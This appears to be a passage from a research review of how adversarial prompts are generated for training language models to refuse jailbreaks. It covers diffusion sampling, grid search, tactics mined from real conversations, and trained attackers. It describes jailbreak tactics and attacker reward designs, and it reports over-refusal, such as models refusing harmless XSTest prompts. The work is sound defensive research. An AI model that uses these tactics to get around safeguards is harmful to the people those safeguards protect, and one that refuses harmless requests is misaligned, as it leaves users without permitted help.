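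ASD does much better on PAIR, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because ASD trains on attacks from PAIR, GCG, Best-of-N and AutoDAN, while DAT trains on none of these. ASD also makes about 228,000 attempts in every round to collect new attacks against the latest version of the model, while DAT samples and scores 100,000 prompts once. For Llama-3, Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran ten rounds and report the seventh, which had the lowest combined ASR among those they tested fully. The ninth and tenth rounds had 14% and 16%, so the 8% makes ASD look slightly better than it should.

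ASD also trains on diffusion-sampled prompts, since its attacks include LLaDA prompts (Inpainting) of the same kind as DAT's. After the first round, these made up 77% of the attacks that still worked on Qwen2.5 and 81% of those that still worked on Llama-3. By then, GCG and Best-of-N produced almost no successful attacks. This is good evidence, independent of DAT's own tests, that the generator is useful, although Inpainting also had the most attempts.

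ASD also doesn't solve over-refusal. On Llama-3, it answered slightly more harmless prompts than DAT, but on Qwen2.5 it answered only 31.2%, compared with DAT's 50.0%. Some of its refusals are odd. When asked how to end a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. ASD's advantage in recovering from the start of a harmful answer also did not hold on Llama-3. When given eight tokens of such an answer, the ASD and DAT versions both complied in 9% of cases, but the DAT version explicitly refused in 16%, compared with 6% for the ASD version.

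A model can reach a low ASR by refusing harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues' ablations show. One round of ASD without the term for harmless prompts reduced the combined ASR on Llama-3 to 1%, but the resulting model refused every harmless prompt in XSTest. Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with harmless examples included, reduced the ASR to 2%, but that model answered only 3.6% of the harmless prompts.

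Using both methods gave the lowest combined ASR of any model that still answered a fair number of harmless requests. Two rounds of ASD on top of the DAT version of Qwen2.5 cut the combined ASR from 44% to 1%, while compliance with harmless prompts fell from 50.0% to 35.2%. The choice of training prompts seems to be separate from the choice of how the model learns from them, so a developer who likes DAT's prompts doesn't have to keep its single fixed refusal.

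## The case for other generators and for prompts from real users

Instead of rewording her question, a customer who wants the soup kitchen's secret recipe could claim to be the new cook, or ask for a story in which a grandmother teaches the recipe to a child. Researchers call these strategies tactics, and the same tactic can be used for many different requests. Diffusion sampling may be poor at finding them, because LLaDA's base model learned from ordinary documents, few of which show someone trying to persuade an assistant. This could help explain why DAT gave much less protection against PAIR's rewritten prompts than against prompts from its own generator.

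On this view, a developer should get training prompts from a generator that follows instructions about tactics, or from attacks that people have already tried. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published an early collection of 38,961 recorded attacks on Anthropic's models. The collection contains real tactics, but it doesn't grow by itself. Other researchers have used language models to write new attacks, with varying amounts of human guidance.

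### Language models as question writers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to find questions that would make another misbehave. The target was a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot. The model underlying the chatbot also wrote the questions, and a smaller model classified the replies as offensive or not.

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating questions. The simplest was to give the model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Half a million different questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then put some of these questions into the list as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the rate of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied. Fine-tuning the model on the successful questions gave a similar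 rate with less variety.

The last method was reinforcement learning, which trained the question writer $p_r$ to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \alpha\, D_{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_0).$$

The reward $R$ is higher when the reply $y$ to question $x$ is more offensive, and $\alpha$ controls how closely the question-writing model must stay to $p_0$, the same model before this training. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set written by paid people. With $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to repeatedly ask what someone would do if they were invisible, because such questions drew offensive replies.

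Perez and colleagues wanted to find failures before release, and their suggested repairs include removing examples from the chatbot's training text and blocking certain phrases. The "invisible" questions would be nearly useless for refusal training, since the chatbot would mainly learn to be careful about invisibility. A generator rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works, so anyone who wants varied training prompts has to counteract this tendency.

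### A grid of risks and styles

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps its prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the hundred cells holds one prompt.

Suppose the categories were secret recipes instead of risks. The search might pick a random prompt, such as a role play about soup, and try to improve a different cell, such as misspelt requests for cake. Llama 2 70B rewrites the prompt twice, first to replace soup with cake and then to replace the role play with misspelling. The search discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The search keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. When choosing a cell to improve, it favours those whose prompts are still weak.

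The search doesn't need collected prompts, because a language model writes the first ones from the risk categories. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew answers that GPT-4 considered unsafe. This attack success rate (ASR) is a share of prompts, not of behaviours. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the ASR rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording among the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Even with a grid, the search tended to reuse one successful prompt in many cells.

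For training data, the researchers filled fifteen grids with a total of 1,500 prompts targeting Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on the prompts from twelve grids, paired with refusals written by Llama 2 70B, and kept the other three grids for testing.

| Test | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 0.3% |
| 300 held-out prompts, Llama Guard as judge | 95% | 0.7% |
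| PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| New grid search against the fine-tuned model | 92% | 39% |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look, because the held-out prompts came from the same cells, rewriting model and target as the training prompts. The new search is a harder test because it could adapt to the fine-tuned model, and it still found working prompts for about 39% of cells. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to lower this figure.

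The model reportedly lost almost no general ability, with MMLU falling from 41.2% to 40.5% and a helpfulness score from 0.518 to 0.513. These scores don't measure whether the model began to refuse harmless role play, which is a real risk because the fine-tuning data contained only adversarial prompts.

It is also unclear how harmful the answers were. When Samvelyan and colleagues directed the search at JailbreakBench's hundred specific behaviours, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but on only seven according to JailbreakBench's own classifier. Many prompts in the grid may have drawn answers that were unpleasant but of little use to an attacker.

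### Tactics from real conversations

A grid with ten styles leaves out any style that its designers didn't think of. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way to collect tactics from people who were using chatbots for their own purposes. The researchers started with two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept about 16,850 prompts that came from flagged conversations and also drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 by hand and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then marked these tactics in all the prompts, named new ones, and found 105,438 instances. Grouping instances with similar definitions produced 5,688 clusters.

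That number depends on the size of the logs and on how finely the researchers separated tactics. The same procedure found 510 clusters in 666 prompts from the Do Anything Now collection, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared, so the logs may have yielded more clusters largely because they contain 25 times as many prompts. The number of tactics per prompt, a fairer comparison, was 6.3 in the logs, 6.6 in the Do Anything Now prompts and 4.6 in PAIR's. It was only 1.8 in a sample of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public safety data, so public training data contained few of the tactics that people were using.

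To make a new prompt, WildTeaming selects a few tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. The model might combine the claim to be the new cook with the grandmother's story, even if nobody in the logs tried both together. Two classifiers then remove prompts that are off topic or too mild.

The researchers measured how many different successful prompts this could find for each of 159 HarmBench behaviours. Their score is

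$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{ASR}^{@i},$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}$ is the share of behaviours for which thirty attempts yield at least $i$ clearly different successes. A method that always finds one success and never a second scores 20%. AutoDAN scored 19% to 20% on four open models, PAIR 60% to 65%, and WildTeaming 87% to 89%. On GPT-4, PAIR scored 45% and WildTeaming 60%, although the two were nearly equal at finding a single success. An attacker who needs only one success would hardly notice the difference, but it matters to a developer who wants many training prompts per behaviour.

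The researchers used this method to build WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It has four parts:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, paired with refusals
- 82,728 disguised versions of such requests, also paired with refusals
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with answers
- 78,706 disguised harmless requests, paired with answers

A disguised harmless request might use the grandmother's story to ask for a recipe that isn't secret. A model trained on both versions can't rely on the story alone to decide whether to refuse.

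To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama-2 7B base model on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They then left out parts of the safety data. The first three columns show the attack success rate (ASR), and the last two show how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Safety data | Plain harmful (HarmBench) | Do Anything Now | Disguised harmful | Disguised harmless refused | XSTest harmless refused |
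|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Disguised parts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

Training on plain requests did very little to stop the model from answering disguised harmful ones. It still answered 57.5% of them, which supports the claim that the training data also needs examples of disguise tactics.

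The harmless look-alikes reduced refusals of disguised harmless requests from 54.4% to 1.6%. More surprisingly, they also lowered the attack success rate of the Do Anything Now prompts from 36.7% to 14.0%. Perhaps training on the look-alikes makes the model's refusals depend less on the disguise and more on the request inside it, which would also help with disguises that weren't in the training data.

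The model trained on all four parts of WildJailbreak refused 8.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, hardly more than the model trained without safety data. Models trained with DAT refused about half, but the two results come from different starting models and judges. The disguised prompts in the table came from the same pipeline as the training data, and none of the main tests adapted its prompts to the fine-tuned model, the way GCG and PAIR did in Hu and colleagues' tests. The WildJailbreak results are good evidence that a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful prompts without making it refuse many harmless ones, but they are weaker evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

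The method also needs far more data than DAT, which uses 1,600 prompts. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model noticeably safer, but the researchers used up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, gave their attacker neither a list of tactics nor examples of attacks. The attacker is a language model with 14 billion parameters that rewrites harmful requests, and reinforcement learning rewards it for rewrites that Llama-3.1 8B answers harmfully. The reward is a product,

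$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}, \qquad S_{\text{bypass}} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, and $I_{\text{intent}}$ measures how well the answer serves the original request. All four lie between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the two scores keeps the attacker from scoring well with an easy question that does little to serve the original request. If the bakery's customer wants the secret lemon cake recipe, the attacker could ask "What makes a cake moist?" and get a full but unhelpful answer, with a bypass score of 1 and an intent score of 0.2. A better rewrite might get part of the recipe, with a bypass score of 0.5 and an intent score of 0.6. The better rewrite has the higher product (0.3 against 0.2), although the question about moist cakes has the higher sum (1.2 against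 1.1).

The defender then learns from the successful rewrites in two stages. The first is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. Markasserithodi and colleagues used about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites. An answer that complies scores zero, and a refusal scores at least 0.55, with extra credit for a good explanation and a pointer to something safe. The original model complied with nearly every rewrite, so its answers to a given rewrite usually all scored zero, which gave it little to learn from. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites.

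In the second stage, the half-trained model writes many answers to each rewrite, and a filter keeps its best refusal. Where it never refuses, another model writes the refusal. The defender then practises on these refusals, on refusals of the plain requests, and on ordinary harmless questions from the Alpaca collection, in equal parts. (The paper describes this as one harmful example per harmless one, but three equal parts make it two to one.)

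The cycle can repeat, with the attacker training against the new defender. The table shows the mean StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, on JailbreakBench after one and three cycles. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. The defender trained on none of these attacks.

| Attack | Original model | One cycle | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.278 |
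| TAP | 0.501 | 0.229 | 0.073 |
| AutoDAN | 0.509 | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| PAP | 0.646 | 0.298 | 0.103 |
| Translation | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| All five, including a second test set | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.115 |

One cycle reduced the overall mean by 43.2%, and three reduced it by 76%. Protection improved most against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the attacker's rewrites, based on a comparison with a defender trained on PAIR's prompts. Attacks that translate prompts into low-resource languages worked somewhat better on JailbreakBench than before, although their scores stayed low, presumably because training gave the attacker no incentive to use languages such as Zulu.

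A mean StrongREJECT score is not an ASR and can fall without any new refusals. Under PAIR on JailbreakBench, the defender refused 11% of the time both before and after the first cycle, so the whole improvement came from vaguer or less convincing answers. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning marked out of ten, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, and this loss of capability could by itself explain some of the weaker harmful answers. One appendix lists JailbreakBench among the sources of the attacker's training requests, while another mentions only BeaverTails, the source of the second test set. If the first appendix is right, some of the test requests may not have been new.

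Markasserithodi and colleagues base their headline claim of no false refusals on a hundred ordinary Alpaca prompts. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the defender answered only 44.4%, and only 8% of those about harmful-sounding acts in games or fiction. They give no XSTest figure for the original model, so it is unclear how much the training lowered these rates. They argue that the refusals make sense because most jailbreaks use fiction and role play, but WildJailbreak suggests that the loss is avoidable. The defender's training included harmful requests in fictional settings, while its only harmless examples were ordinary questions, which encouraged it to treat fiction as a warning sign. Running the attacker on harmless requests as well would add harmless examples in fictional settings.

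### Synthesizing the responses

A developer can also keep the prompts and synthesize harmful responses to them. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) does this for preference training, which requires a good and a bad response to each prompt. Safety-trained models readily produce the good response, a refusal, but seldom the bad one. The paper therefore uses an attack called Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection (RAAI), which intervenes during generation to make the model produce the answer it would have refused to give. A classifier checks that the refusal is safe and that the other response is harmful.

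They took 2,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's public data and trained models to lower the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $y$ is the refusal, $\hat y$ the harmful response, $|y|$ and $|\hat y|$ their lengths in tokens, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fixed settings. Dividing by length matters because refusals are short. A ten-token refusal with a log-probability of $-5$ is more probable as a whole than a 200-token recipe with $-60$. Per token, though, the recipe has the better score, $-0.3$ against $-0.5$, so the loss still pushes the model toward refusing.

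This training reduced the average share of harmful answers across four test sets from about 37% to 7.6% for an Alpaca model and from 35.4% to 16.9% for Mistral 7B. Scores on MMLU and two other tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 0.2 points. The quality of the bad responses mattered. When Chae and colleagues used responses from a different attack, which often left sentences broken or unfinished, Mistral's share of harmful answers rose slightly, to 41.2%.

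The test prompts appear to be the benchmarks' plain requests, so the results don't show how well the models would resist disguised ones. Chae and colleagues left Llama and Qwen out of the training experiments because these models already refused too well to show much benefit. DAT may be most useful as a supplement to other methods. It starts from a hundred fixed openings of harmful responses, and complete, varied responses could give the diffusion model more to work from.

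### What developers report using

Developers say little publicly about where their safety prompts come from. One exception is the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), which reports that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

That is evidence that a major developer found grid search worth using, but it comes from one of the method's inventors and doesn't show how much the prompts helped. The grid search described above still reached about 92% on Llama 3 8B. The thesis refers only to Llama 3 models in general, so the 8B model may not have been trained on such prompts. If it was, they gave it little protection against a new search.

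No developer appears to have reported using a diffusion model to write prompts for safety training. The method is recent and most safety data is secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence against the approach.

### Comparison with diffusion sampling

| Source of prompts | What the developer controls | Main cost | Use of a target model | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted question writer | Topic | Many questions for each success | To find the successes | Labelled conversations for the judge |
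| Grid search | Topic and tactic | Thousands of rewrites by a large model | In every round | Risk categories, styles and worked examples |
| Mined tactics | Topic and tactic | GPT-4 to find tactics and help write prompts | None while writing prompts | About 17,000 prompts from real users |
| Trained attacker | Topic | Reinforcement learning | Throughout training | About 1,000 harmful requests |
| Diffusion sampling | Topic, through the response | 1,000 samples per response | Only to filter | Harmful behaviours and response openings |

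Diffusion sampling gives a developer no direct way to request a particular tactic. The closest alternative, fixing the first words of the prompt, worked poorly in Lüdke and colleagues' tests. Grid search and mined tactics let a developer request role play about a given subject and then check that the training set contains some. But they can't supply a tactic that is missing from their list, and people's tactics may change after researchers compile it. Diffusion sampling and trained attackers don't need such a list, although CHASE's attacker mostly arrived at the fictional settings that people already used.

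The compute requirements are harder to compare because the methods use models of such different sizes. Grid search runs 2,000 rounds for each of fifteen grids, or 30,000 rounds for 1,500 prompts, which is twenty rounds per prompt. DAT generates and scores 62.5 candidates for each prompt it keeps. But each round of grid search needs two rewrites and several comparisons from a model with 70 billion parameters, while LLaDA has eight billion. CHASE ran on a single graphics card, but its attacker has to be retrained in every cycle.

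Prompts found by searching against a target model may also be less reusable. On average, Samvelyan and colleagues' prompts were about half as successful on other models as on the model used to find them. Prompts found with Llama 2 7B succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, while prompts found with Mistral 7B succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2 7B. A developer would therefore do better to search against a well-defended model. Diffusion sampling avoids this problem, but so do mined tactics, which need no target to produce prompts.

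Diffusion sampling has the practical advantage that a base model doesn't refuse to write harmful prompts. Most directed generators are instruction-tuned assistants, which sometimes refuse, as the ordinary Llama-3 did when asked for paraphrases.

For a developer worried about over-refusal, the strongest reason to choose a directed generator is that it keeps the tactic separate from the request. The same disguise can be applied to both harmful and harmless requests, which is how WildJailbreak got its 78,706 disguised harmless prompts. A diffusion-sampled prompt has no separate disguise to transfer, and DAT's harmless data consists of ordinary conversations, which do little to teach a model when a suspicious-looking prompt is safe to answer.

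## Whether more diverse prompts make refusals more robust

Diffusion sampling, grid search and mined tactics all aim to make training prompts more diverse, which can mean adding more prompts, more ways of wording a request, more attack strategies or more harmful topics. A training set can have plenty of one and little of another. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), for example, uses 1,600 prompts that vary a good deal in wording but cover only the hundred HarmBench behaviours it started from.

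### Measuring diversity

| What varies | Harmless example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Sixteen questions about lemon cake instead of one | A count of distinct prompts |
| Wording | "How do I bake a lemon cake?" and "What goes into a lemon sponge?" | Shared word sequences, or similarity of embeddings |
| Attack strategy | A plain question and a claim to be the new baker | Spread over a list of strategies |
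| Topic | Lemon cake and tomato soup | Number of behaviours, or spread over categories |

Sixteen near-copies of a prompt still count as sixteen prompts. Self-BLEU detects copies by checking how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in the other texts. But "How do I bake a lemon cake?" and "How do I bake a carrot cake?" share six of their seven words, so they look repetitive even though they ask for different recipes. A question about lemon sponge can ask for nearly the same thing as the first question while sharing only two words with it.

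Sentence embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $n$ prompts with embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. A lower mean counts as more diverse. Here are three prompts with invented embeddings:

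| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A. How do I bake a lemon cake? | (1, 0, 0) |
| B. How did people bake lemon cakes? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| C. Write a story in which a baker explains her lemon cake. | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Each embedding has length 1, so the similarity of two prompts is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in their embeddings. It is 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.48 for B and C, which gives a mean of 0.63. If "Purple ladder seventeen, yes" replaces the story and has the embedding (0, 0, 1), the three similarities become 0.8, 0 and 0, and the mean falls to 0.27. By this measure the set is now much more diverse, although a meaningless prompt has replaced a useful one.

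Unrelated subjects have the same effect as nonsense. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) calculated one minus the mean similarity for answers to a wide range of general questions. People and twelve language models all scored between 0.94 and 0.97, close to the score of 1 for texts with nothing in common. The scores of people and models hardly differed, though people's answers repeated noticeably fewer word sequences.

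The score can also miss changes in wording that affect whether a model refuses. An embedding model would probably place the past-tense question about lemon cakes close to the present-tense one, but rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%.

The diversity score also depends on which pairs go into the average. *AutoRed* (2025), a method for generating adversarial prompts, applies the formula either to pairs of generated prompts or to each generated prompt and the text it started from. In the second case, a high score shows only that the prompts differ from their starting texts, and they could still all be similar to one another. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) instead uses semantic entropy, which groups texts by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. It calculates the entropy separately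 for each prompt and then averages the results, so differences in subject between prompts don't inflate the score.

None of these scores directly counts strategies. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, argue that an attacker rewarded for novel text can collect the reward by rephrasing one strategy over and over. They sort attacks into a grid of twelve risk categories and the ten attack styles from Samvelyan and colleagues' grid search. If $p_b$ is the share of attacks in cell $b$, the diversity score is

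$$-\frac{1}{\log 120} \sum_{b} p_b \log p_b,$$

which is 0 when all attacks fall in one cell and 1 when they spread evenly over all 120.

This score still combines variety of style with variety of topic. Attacks spread evenly over twelve topics but all in one style score $\log 12 / \log 120$, or 0.52, while attacks on one topic spread evenly over all ten styles score 0.48. A developer who wants to measure variety of style alone would have to score it separately.

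Yu and colleagues also use the grid to train their attacker. A prompt for the emptiest cell gets the full diversity bonus, and one for an overcrowded cell gets none. A failed attack halves the bonus. The attacker labels its own strategy, so it could get a bonus for a mislabelled prompt that adds no variety. Yu and colleagues audit the labels afterwards for such errors. They report that the method makes models more robust to unfamiliar attacks. But it also trains the defender on old attacks that it might otherwise forget, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

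### One to sixteen diffusion prompts

Hu and colleagues measured a mean similarity of 0.178 among their diffusion samples, lower than among prompts from GCG or Best-of-N. This is unsurprising because GCG adds a string to the original request and Best-of-N scrambles its characters, so both keep most of the request. LLaDA, the diffusion model, is given only the response and generates the whole prompt. A comparison with prompts from mined tactics or a trained attacker would be more informative.

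Some of the variety behind the low similarity may also be useless for training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that most of LLaDA's prompts fail even on ordinary models. These prompts, including any that have little to do with the request, also lower the mean similarity. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they calculated 0.178 before or after discarding the less effective prompts, or whether they compared prompts for the same behaviour or different behaviours.

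Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained versions of Llama-3 8B on between one and sixteen diffusion prompts per behaviour and tested each version with Inpainting, the attack that samples its prompts from LLaDA. The ASR fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with sixteen. Compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts stayed at about 40%, so the additional prompts didn't noticeably increase over-refusal.

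The fall is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hu and colleagues write that they kept the number of updates equal across all trained models. If that includes these versions, the comparison is between training on one prompt repeatedly and training on sixteen, which is a fairer test of variety than giving each version the same number of passes through its data. With equal passes, the sixteen-prompt version would have been trained on sixteen times as many harmful examples, so the fall could be due to more training instead of more variety. Even with equal updates, the comparison doesn't show how different the sixteen prompts have to be, and light rewordings of a single effective prompt might have done nearly as well.

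Even the one-prompt version had some variety, because it trained on a hundred prompts, one for each behaviour. The past-tense repair showed that a model can learn a way of phrasing requests from some behaviours and recognise it in others. This may be why one diffusion prompt per behaviour gave an ASR of 54%, compared with 88% for Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT) on ordinary prompts in the main results.

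The ablation reports ASR only for Inpainting, so it shows only that training on more LLaDA prompts protects against other LLaDA prompts. That protection may not extend to prompts written in other ways. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests, DAT gave much less protection against PAIR's rewordings.

The ablation doesn't test Hu and colleagues' theorem, although they present the falling ASR as evidence for it. The theorem's bound depends on how close LLaDA's distribution is to the true one. Drawing sixteen samples instead of one gives a better estimate of the average loss over LLaDA's prompts, but it doesn't bring the two distributions closer.

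The ablation also disagrees with the main results. With the same number of prompts, DAT's Inpainting ASR on Llama-3 was 22% in the ablation but 32% in the main results. The model in the main results answered 46.4% of harmless prompts, slightly more than the models in the ablation, so the ablation model may refuse more often. Whatever the reason, a ten-point gap between two supposedly equivalent models means that small differences in the ablation are weak evidence.

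### Effective and ineffective prompts

Hu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which sixteen diffusion prompts are used. They trained one model on the sixteen most effective of 1,000 samples per behaviour and another on the sixteen least effective, then compared them at equal compliance with harmless requests. The table gives the share of behaviours on which each model withstood Inpainting, with the one-prompt version and CAT for reference.

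| Training prompts per behaviour | Behaviours withstood |
|---|---|
| 16 most effective diffusion prompts | 78% |
| 1 effective diffusion prompt | 46% |
| 16 least effective diffusion prompts | 39% |
| Ordinary prompts (CAT, main results) | 12% |

More prompts helped a great deal when the prompts were effective. Sixteen ineffective prompts did no better than one effective prompt, presumably because the model already refused most of them and had little left to learn. This suggests finding effective prompts first and then looking for variety among them. It also supports Yu and colleagues' choice to give failed attacks a smaller diversity bonus.

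The gap between 39% and 46% is only about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that one effective prompt is better than sixteen ineffective ones. A model trained on the least effective diffusion prompts also withstood 39% of behaviours, compared with 12% for CAT, so Hu and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that prompts outside the effective region don't contribute effectively to robustness. The CAT model answered slightly more harmless prompts and came from a different experiment, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The model seems to learn something about LLaDA's style even from ineffective diffusion prompts.

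The sixteen worst prompts of a thousand are also an extreme choice. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that about 1% of LLaDA's prompts were blank, or ten in a thousand, so the worst sixteen could be mostly blank or irrelevant. A fairer test of variety without effectiveness would use clear, varied requests that the model already refuses. Hu and colleagues also don't report how similar the prompts within each set were, so the best and worst sets may differ in variety as well as effectiveness.

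### Prompts from a single attack

The diffusion experiments vary the number of prompts from the same generator, while Markasserithodi and colleagues changed the source of the prompts. They repeated CHASE's defender training with prompts collected from PAIR instead of prompts from CHASE's own attacker, and kept the starting model, settings and tests the same.

The PAIR prompts reduced the mean StrongREJECT score from 0.479 to 0.342 (28.6%), and the CHASE prompts reduced it to 0.272 (43.2%). These percentages are relative reductions in the score, not percentage points of ASR. The table shows the scores for each attack, averaged over the two test sets.

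| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 |

Training on PAIR prompts gave strong protection against PAIR but very little against other attacks. The overall mean includes PAIR, so it overstates how well the PAIR-trained model resists other attacks. Without PAIR, the mean reductions are 8.9% and 50.6%.

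However, an attacker can choose whichever method works best, which would be PAP against the PAIR-trained defender (a score of 0.535) and PAIR against the CHASE-trained defender (0.508). By that standard the two defenders are almost equally weak, and neither is much safer than the original model, whose score was 0.667. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report training a defender on both kinds of prompt, which would be the obvious next step.

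The swap was meant to test whether CHASE's results depend on reinforcement learning finding especially useful prompts, or whether any sufficiently diverse collection would work. It can't settle this, because the PAIR prompts come from a different source and also represent only one attack. A broad collection from another source, such as WildJailbreak, would have been a better comparison.

It is also unclear how much more diverse the CHASE prompts were, because Markasserithodi and colleagues don't measure the diversity of either set or report how many PAIR prompts they used. Their attacker relies heavily on fiction and role play, which other attacks also use, so its prompts may have transferred well because they contained the right strategies rather than a wide range of them. Even so, the CHASE-trained defender failed against 27.8% of the hand-written role-play jailbreaks in one benchmark,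 though it withstood every plain request and every ready-made GCG and PAIR prompt in that benchmark. The swap also doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of CHASE's advantage could come from its defender refusing more requests of every kind.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gives further evidence for using several attacks. It trains a model to work out an answer and check its safety before replying. One version trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples, and the full version also trained on prompts from PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, a program that mutates hand-written jailbreaks. The full version resisted TAP and ReNeLLM better, although neither attack was in the training data. But it also had more training examples, and TAP is closely related to PAIR, so at least one of the two attacks was partly familiar.

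The same study found that as few as 500 training examples gave strong protection against several attacks. This suggests that the number of prompts may matter less than their content, at least when the model also learns a procedure for checking its answers.

### Training data from several models

Some results suggest the opposite. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 on about 13,500 everyday questions from the public Dolly dataset. In one condition, a single Llama model wrote all the answers. In another, four models from different developers each answered a quarter of the questions. The questions were the same in both conditions, so only the answers differed. Other versions were trained on answers written by people.

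Schaffelder and Gatt then sent the fine-tuned models harmful requests, both plain and inside human-written jailbreaks. A judge rated each answer's harmfulness and quality from one to five, and an answer counted as dangerous if it scored at least four on both.

The single-source version of the smaller Llama produced 36.3% of the dangerous answers to the jailbreaks, where an even share among the four versions, including the original, would have been 25%. This fits the idea that variety protects a model. For the larger Llama, the result depended on the size of the models that wrote the training answers. Dangerous answers became more common as the source models got larger when there were several sources, but less common when a medium-sized model replaced a small one as the only source.

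Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models each have a consistent approach to safety, and that mixing their answers gives the new model conflicting signals. Part of the pattern may also arise because the medium-sized single source was the same 70-billion-parameter Llama that they were fine-tuning. This version trained on its own answers, so the training may have changed it less. That can't fully explain the pattern, because the smaller Llama also trained on its own answers in the single-source condition. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the other effects of mixing different models' styles and safety training.

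The experiment is also quite different from refusal training. It varies ordinary answers rather than harmful prompts, and measures how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning unrelated to safety, so it provides little evidence against training on varied harmful prompts. But it gives developers a reason to be careful when collecting refusals from several models, since one might refuse a borderline request that another answers.

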